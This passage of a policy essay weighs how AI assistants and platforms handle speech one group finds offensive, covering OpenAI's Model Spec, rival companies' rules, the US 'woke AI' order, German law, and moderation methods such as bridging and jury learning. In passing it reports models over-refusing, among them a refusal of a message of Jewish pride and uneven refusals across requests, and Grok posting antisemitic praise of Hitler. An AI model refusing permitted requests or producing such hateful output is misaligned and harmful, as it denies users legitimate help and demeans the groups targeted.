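| A sketch that shows his followers as vermin | Decline, or offer a version without that | Little |

Under OpenAI's rules, whether the model may write the essay on trans women depends on whether the essay's central claim "demeans" a protected group. If the model decides that it does, the root-level ban overrides the user-level permission to argue any position, and nothing the user adds can change that. The Stalin example suggests that the model should write a calm essay about sports or bathrooms. But the trans users object that the central claim insults them however calmly someone puts it, and the rule contains no test for deciding whether they are right.

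A similar example from 2025 avoids this problem. A user asks for a paragraph calling conversion therapy for gay and trans people outdated and harmful. The model writes it and adds that the criticism is of the practice, "not a condemnation of any religion or group". This distinction works because a therapy is separate from the people who believe in it. In Case 1, the disputed claim is about what trans women are, so there is no practice to criticize instead.

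Case 2 is easier. The founder is one historical person, and the ban concerns attacks on groups. An explicit request overrides the rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals, and OpenAI tells the model to help with creative work without imposing an objective viewpoint. These points favor writing the sketch. A developer who builds an app for a congregation may still tell the model never to joke about the founder, because OpenAI gives developers wide latitude to restrict their products.

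The 2026 version adds considerations that favor the believers. Newsroom America reports that the new value of care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. Those norms depend on the setting, since a devout family may forbid mocking the founder and a comedy club may expect jokes about everyone. Because OpenAI made care a default, a user who clearly wants satire can probably set it aside.

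Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new version that suggests how the model might handle the user who plans to send the sketch to a devout aunt. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. The model may point out the likely consequences, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. So it can mention the aunt's feelings once and then write the sketch.

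It is less clear whether the model should ask what the sketch is for. For requests that might involve crime, the 2025 version prohibits the model from asking about a user's purpose to decide whether to refuse. It would be strange for the model to screen requests for jokes this way when it can't do so for requests about bombs. The model could still ask about the audience to make the sketch funnier, and if the user mentions a funeral notice in reply, the model has a reason to object.

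Mowshowitz complains that the new examples avoid difficult cases. The older example about misgendering does too, because almost nobody thinks a pronoun matters more than a nuclear war. It doesn't help a model decide how to respond to a user who wants an essay that refers to a living trans politician as a man. Easy examples are still useful, since models fail easy cases too, as when one refused to respond to a message of Jewish pride. But OpenAI could also add the essay from Case 1, with an acceptable answer and the reasons for it. That would publicly commit OpenAI to an answer that one side finds harmful, which may be why such examples are rare.

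### Other developers' rules

Google's guidelines for its Gemini app set the goal of being as helpful as possible while avoiding "real-world harm or offense". This treats offense, like harm, as something to avoid, which Feinberg would have accepted only with his balancing test. The detailed rules are narrower and cover calls for violence, dehumanizing statements and support for discrimination based on legally protected traits. A sketch about a religion's founder therefore falls under the general goal but probably not under any specific ban.

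Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) relies more on judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the 2026 Model Spec widened the difference. Anthropic's unranked list of values for Claude to weigh includes both fairness and the safety of vulnerable groups, so Claude has to decide case by case whether the two sides' claims count equally. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. In Case 2, this favors writing the sketch, because most of those users would harm nobody with it.

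Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's leaked internal standards for its chatbots allowed statements that demean people on the basis of protected traits, such as a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, but banned dehumanizing language. OpenAI bans both. Meta's distinction gives reviewers a clearer line, but it permits text that nearly everyone in the debate over hate speech would call hateful.

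xAI has published some of the instructions it gives Grok. In July 2025 one line told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the line. The company mainly blamed older instructions that had become active by mistake, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The writers of those lines presumably wanted blunt answers. A model that learns to discount offense can also stop noticing harm.

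More of these documents are appearing. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published its own in September 2026, and that OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the balance in the new Model Spec.

### The American order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, not to the versions companies offer the public. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles:

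- **Truth-seeking.** A model gives truthful answers to factual questions, gives priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

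Neutrality in this sense concerns what a developer intends and discloses, and doesn't require equal refusal rates. If an assistant refuses more jokes about women than about men because of an accident in training, the developer has arguably not broken the rule, even if the gap is large. A developer that openly gave vulnerable groups extra protection might also have a defense, since users could see the policy. An agency would probably reject that defense, because the order's introduction includes systemic racism, unconscious bias and "transgenderism" in its list of objectionable ideas.

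The introduction also gives three examples of bias. An image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures. A model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other races. Another model said that nobody should misgender a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The second is a failure on a mirrored request, and a company that wants equal treatment should take it seriously whatever it thinks of the order. The third is nearly the same as the question in OpenAI's 2025 text. People had been using that question to embarrass chatbots since at least early 2024, so the similarity doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote its example for the government. OpenAI had already committed itself to "intellectual freedom" without arbitrary restrictions in February 2025, five months before the order, in a note added to its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024).

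Supporters of the order can fairly say that a government should not pay for software with a hidden political slant, but the order names only one side's ideas as dogma. Because it introduces them with "such as", the principle should also cover a model that treats "trans women are men" as settled truth. An official who has read only the examples might not test for that.

Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025 requires agencies to obtain a few basic documents from each vendor, including its acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works and where it falls short. Agencies also need a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. For some purchases, they can ask for more, such as the vendor's hidden instructions to the model and its bias tests. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. This mild form of enforcement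 rewards companies for publishing documents like the Model Spec. The guidance doesn't set a maximum gap or prescribe a test.

That same month, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, proposed a clause that went further. The draft would bar models from refusing to produce an output on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. Read literally, this would override OpenAI's ban on hateful content, which American law doesn't require. Most agencies have little use for such content, but one that studies extremist propaganda might want realistic examples to train its filters.

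### One model under two legal systems

Germany's criminal code prohibits inciting hatred against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups and other parts of the population, as well as denying the Holocaust in public. It also prohibits publicly insulting a religion if this is likely to disturb the peace. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that knows it is hosting illegal content must act quickly or risk liability. The largest platforms must also reduce the risk that such content spreads, while taking account of the effect on free expression.

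European lawmakers wrote the act mainly for material that users upload, so it suits an assistant's public posts, such as Grok's on X, better than its private answers, which it fits badly. In November 2025, French prosecutors began examining posts in which Grok had repeated a Holocaust denier's claims about the gas chambers at Auschwitz.

The two systems conflict less than their politics suggest. A model that accurately states what happened at Auschwitz satisfies both the American principle of truth-seeking and German criminal law. Neither system requires an assistant to write abuse or to refuse a calm argument about sex and gender. The post in Case 1 is probably legal in Germany. A private sketch in Case 2 should be too, since the German ban on insulting religion concerns public attacks.

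Rules in different countries could conflict over a public sketch about a religious founder. Suppose a developer worries that a savage version, posted beside a German mosque's or church's announcement, might break the law. The easiest precaution is to train the model to refuse all sketches about religious founders. Because of a law that covers only a few public uses in one country, the model would then refuse former believers everywhere, and even a federal employee in Ohio whose agency's contract bars refusals based on the vendor's own policies. The Oversight Board's test of protest flyers suggests that something similar can already happen. Several models refused more often when asked to criticize rulers who punish critics, even though the requests came from Australia.

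A developer can reduce the problem by keeping the trained model permissive and adding restrictions in the products it sells in Germany. OpenAI's hierarchy allows such restrictions at the level just below root. But OpenAI also places some legal compliance at the root level. Mowshowitz's earlier review, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a top-level rule against producing illegal content, and by his account the 2026 version puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws". It isn't obvious which laws apply to a user in Munich who posts to an American site.

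Local restrictions are also easier to defend if users know about them. In the 2025 text, OpenAI promises more openness when it significantly changes a model's behavior because of local law, especially where fundamental rights are involved. The user in Munich should therefore learn that the request was refused because of German law, not because it was disrespectful.

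## Methods for deciding when both claims stand

OpenAI's rules leave the model to judge whether the claim in Case 1 demeans trans people, and neither American nor German law settles the question. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to handle such disputes without first ruling on who is right. Each gives the decision to someone else, such as the individual reader, a chosen jury or the public.

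### Filters that each reader sets

A platform can let each user hide a post from their own feed instead of removing it for everyone. Some tools hide posts that contain words the user chooses. Others let the user switch off a whole category, or set a slider for how much toxicity to allow. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of disabled people's experiences with online hate, points out that such tools change only what that user sees. It cites a survey in which users saw the tools as a way to control their own experience, not as a limit on free speech.

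In Case 1, a trans user could hide posts about whether trans women are women, and the author's post would stay up for everyone else. Ontario's procedure favors this kind of solution. It also makes offense easy to avoid, which is an important factor in Feinberg's test.

Filters take work to set up, though. Of the 24 users interviewed for *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023), some preferred to ignore offensive posts, some set up filters, and some became frustrated enough to quit social media. A filter that is off by default will mostly help people with the patience to look for it. A platform could turn the filter on for everyone, but if only 5% of users change the setting, the company has decided what the other 95% see. A filtered post then loses most of its audience, much as if the platform had limited its reach.

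Word filters may hide replies that quote a post along with the post itself. AI filters can probably tell the two apart more often, but users then depend on the company's idea of what is hateful. Users in earlier research wanted clearer definitions, finer controls and a way to find out what a filter had hidden.

Filters can't help people who object to knowing that something exists. The believers in Case 2 already don't see the private sketch, so a filter would change nothing for them. Filters also don't protect anyone from the effect of speech on other readers. A trans woman's filter doesn't change what her coworkers read, and if the posts it hides make them think less of her, she may be worse off for not knowing why their attitude has changed. Filters therefore address the trans users' distress much better than their claim of harm.

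### Juries of predicted votes

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed that whoever deploys a moderation system should openly choose whose judgments count. Their method has four steps:

1. Annotators label a large set of comments, and the dataset records traits such as their race, gender and politics.
2. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would label a new comment.
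3. The deployer describes a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four racial groups.
4. The software repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their labels and averages them. The verdict is the median of these averages.

Because the model predicts each juror's vote individually, two trans jurors can disagree. The deployer can see how each juror voted and ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. The jury's makeup can also depend on the subject, with more seats for religious people when a comment is about religion.

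Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors in a large existing dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Their verdicts differed from those of standard software in the 14% of cases mentioned earlier. Predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on the rating scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. These results are more than four years old, and newer language models might predict jurors better.

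Better predictions would not settle Case 1. Suppose a company fills twelve jury seats with trans people and women who oppose removal, and that 90% of the trans jurors but only 10% of the women would call the post hateful. With six seats each, the average is 50%. Moving one seat from the women to the trans jurors raises it to about 57%, and moving one the other way lowers it to about 43%. The company can use the software to see that one seat decides the case, but not to determine who should have it.

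The jurors also never meet, because the software predicts what annotators would have said on their own about a post they have never seen. On a real jury, a woman who opposes removal might change her mind after hearing a trans juror describe her week, or she might change the trans juror's mind.

Later work tries to take the choice of jurors away from the company. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses sortition, choosing people by lot so that the panel resembles the population. It trained versions of an assistant on ratings from different groups, then had GPT-5.2 rank the versions' answers according to 75 rules. About 1,000 American adults had shaped those rules in an earlier exercise by proposing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The version trained on a panel that matched the US adult population ranked first, well above the version trained on all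 available raters.

That result is partly due to the test's design, since a panel that resembles Americans should do well on rules that Americans wrote. In Case 1, such a panel would probably give trans people only one or two seats in a hundred, whereas the moderators in the earlier study greatly increased the share of small groups. Choosing between these juries means choosing between equal and unequal weight, which is the dispute the method was supposed to resolve.

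### Bridging and Community Notes

Bridging favors content that people who usually disagree both accept. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, where volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. When Twitter began testing the system in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, it showed a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful. One political side could reach that share by itself if enough of its members turned up. In February 2022, Twitter switched to a bridging formula, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe:

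predicted rating = general average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The general average reflects how generous raters are, and the rater term shows how much more or less generous this rater is than average. The viewpoints are numbers that the software estimates from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. People who rate notes alike get similar numbers. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

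The note term is the helpfulness that the rest of the formula can't explain. In the original version, Twitter showed a note if this term was at least 0.40 and marked it "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings. When the software fits the formula, it penalizes large note terms five times as heavily as large viewpoints. It therefore attributes one side's enthusiasm to viewpoint where possible, and a note gets a high score only if people with different viewpoints rate it well.

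Suppose volunteers write two notes for the post in Case 1. Note A calls the post hateful. Note B explains what the country's law says about changing one's legal sex. Ten people rate each note, and nine of them find it helpful. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the general average be 0.4, every rater term 0, and every rater's viewpoint either +1 or −1. Fitting the two remaining numbers for each note, with the original penalties, gives the following:

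| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the +1 side | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings from the −1 side | 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Note term | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Predicted rating, +1 side | 0.4 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 1.00 | 0.4 + 0.49 + 0.10 = 0.99 |
| Predicted rating, −1 side | 0.4 + 0.10 − 0.50 = 0.00 | 0.4 + 0.49 − 0.10 = 0.79 |
| Result | Needs more ratings | Appears under the post |

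Both notes would have appeared under the old 84% rule. Under bridging, only Note B appears, because its support comes from both sides. But the trans users complained that the post demeans them, and Note B doesn't address that complaint.

Vague wording may not help a platform find statements that both sides accept. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested this with a simpler bridging score, the lower of two groups' levels of support. A statement that 95% of one group and 10% of the other accept scores 0.10, while one with 60% and 55% support scores 0.55. In four sets of votes from Pol.is, an online tool for public discussion, vaguer statements scored no higher. Vagueness also tended to reduce enthusiasm among people who already supported an idea.

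Bridging has a good record on factual corrections. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at the company, found that people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Those who saw notes chosen by the old rule were 22% less likely to agree. Democrats found the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than other notes, and Republicans about 10 points more.

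The change may also have affected the volunteers. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. Volunteers became less clearly divided into two camps, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Other things changed on Twitter in the same months, so the new formula may not be the only cause. The formula also left more notes undecided than the old rule would have.

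How few depends heavily on the subject. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analyzes 2.3 million notes on X, using data from June 2026.

| Topic | Share of notes that X published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |
| All notes | 10.85% |

The study had no separate category for gender, but notes on Case 1 would probably do about as badly as notes on immigration. Some of the unpublished notes were surely wrong or snide and deserved to fail, but many were not. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, from March 2026, cites a study of misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note. X never showed the note in 74% of cases. Another study the Board cites found that the notes that did appear took 26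 hours on average, while Bertani and colleagues put the half-life of reposts on X at about six hours.

Clear evidence does not always produce agreement. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a rumor about votes for the candidate Spencer Pratt. County records contradicted the rumor, and a federal prosecutor who looked into it found nothing, but Community Notes raters still reached no consensus. Raters who can't agree about a vote count are unlikely to agree about whether a sentence demeans someone.

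The formula also assumes that everyone's disagreements fit on one line. Andreou and Sirivianos found that at least two are needed, one that resembles left and right and another that seems to reflect trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those least divisive on the second line and 11.7% of those most divisive on it. Some of the most divisive notes may have been less helpful, so the gap does not prove that X should have published them.

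A single line poses a particular danger to small groups. A religious conservative and a left-wing feminist who disagree about nearly everything else may both approve of a note saying the post in Case 1 is correct. The formula would count this as agreement across a divide, although trans users are on neither side of it. The Oversight Board warns that notes that majority groups agree on can be misleading or harmful to minorities. The danger also applies to Facebook, because Meta built its notes program from X's formula and lets volunteers add notes to opinions as well as factual claims.

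Under bridging, a post stays up with no note when raters don't agree, which favors the author in Case 1.

### Answers that set out each side's case

If a user asks an assistant whether trans women are men, the assistant can explain the main positions instead of choosing one. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable at a given time. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to give such answers. The model covered more of the perspectives in a human reference set than the alternatives did, including a system that combined answers from models of several communities.

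An answer can include both views and still state them unfairly. Trans users would reject a summary that says they "feel like women", and their opponents would reject one that says they "deny that trans people exist". A better answer might explain that trans women live as women and see being recognized as women as part of equal treatment. It would add that other people use "woman" to mean a kind of body, think some rules should depend on bodies, and mean no contempt by saying so. A developer could test each summary by asking people on that side whether they would accept it as a statement of their view.

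The obvious objection is false balance, which means presenting a settled question as if it were open. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers two measures that help to separate this from pluralism:

- Coverage is the share of defensible views that the answer includes.
- Validity is the share of views in the answer that are defensible.

If a question has four defensible views and an assistant gives five views, including three of those four, its coverage is 75% (three of four) and its validity is 60% (three of five). Adding the deniers' case to an answer about the Holocaust lowers validity without increasing coverage.

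Case 1 contains both kinds of question. The assistant should report what a country's law says about changing one's legal sex, because that is a matter of fact. Whether trans women keep an advantage in a particular sport is also a factual question, so the answer should follow the studies, including any uncertainty in them. What "woman" should mean in a rule about bathrooms is a question about values and definitions, so the assistant should give the arguments on both sides.

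Someone still has to draw up the list of defensible views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* acknowledges that the list depends on who proposed the views and who judged them, and suggests keeping separate lists for different groups. In Case 1, those lists would conflict. Some trans users would find even a balanced discussion of whether they are women insulting, while their opponents would see an answer that omitted the opposing view as censorship. Relying on what society finds acceptable doesn't help a minority whose claims the majority has not yet accepted.

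This method also helps little in Case 2, because the former believer asked for a joke. A sketch that gives the founder's admirers equal time probably isn't very funny, and it isn't what the user wanted.

### Asking the public

A company can also ask ordinary people what its rules should be. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible assistant responses to requests on sensitive subjects. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained each ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

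People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned these gaps into proposals to clarify the wording of rules or change principles. After an internal review, it adopted some for the next version of the Model Spec, postponed others, and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI was less likely to change rules that were higher in its hierarchy. The ban on hateful content, which is the most important rule for Case 1, is at the top, so the public had the least influence over it.

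The exercise also concentrated on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledged that disagreements among them were important, since no single default will satisfy everyone, but left the subject for later research. An average can hide such disagreements. If 10 of 1,000 participants were trans and all 10 rejected a rule that everyone else accepted, the rule would have 99% support. OpenAI also didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, so it is unclear whether they would have recognized their own views in them.

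Asking people about general principles instead of examples can also produce unreliable answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people often endorse principles they have never seriously considered, and that their support can change with the wording. A majority might agree both that assistants should respect people's faith and that they should not enforce religious taboos, but those principles imply opposite answers in Case 2.

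A newer proposal would give each person an AI representative. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. They could join a discussion with AI agents, let an agent interview them and speak for them, or give their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but they liked having a representative better than the single AI. The representative closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion.

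In 5,947 discussions with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that a person gained influence by telling their agent to write longer messages or cooperate less. An advocacy group in Case 1 could teach its members to do this, much as groups now organize complaints. When the researchers first let agents for simulated people write policy statements freely, the agents always agreed at the first opportunity. Lasting disagreement appeared only when they had to divide a fixed budget. Agents representing both sides of Case 1 might similarly agree on a statement about respect for everyone, which would not help a moderator decide what to do about the post. Requiring the agents to decide whether particular posts stay up would be better.

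### Case 1 under all five methods

The table assumes that a platform applies each method to the post "trans women are men".

| Method | Likely result | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| User-set filters | The post stays up, but users can hide it | Trans users, who have to set the filter and still live among people who read the post |
| Jury learning | Depends on who gets the seats | Trans users if the post stays up; women and believers who share the view if it goes |
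| Bridging | The post stays up, probably without a note | Trans users; also the author, if a note does appear |
| Pluralistic answer | The platform's AI adds a summary of both positions | The author, whose post now carries a reply; trans users, who see their identity presented as one side of a debate |
| Public input | The platform applies whatever rule most participants prefer | Whichever side the majority rejects, and small groups most often |

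The choice of method can therefore decide the case. Trans users would do best with a jury that gives them extra seats, and their opponents would do best with bridging, which leaves the post up when the two sides disagree. A company that knows this can pick the method that gives the verdict it wants and present the result as neutral. To prevent that, it should choose the method before it sees the dispute and publish the choice and its reasons. It should also use the same method when the two sides' positions are reversed, such as when women who oppose trans users' views report a post as demeaning to women.
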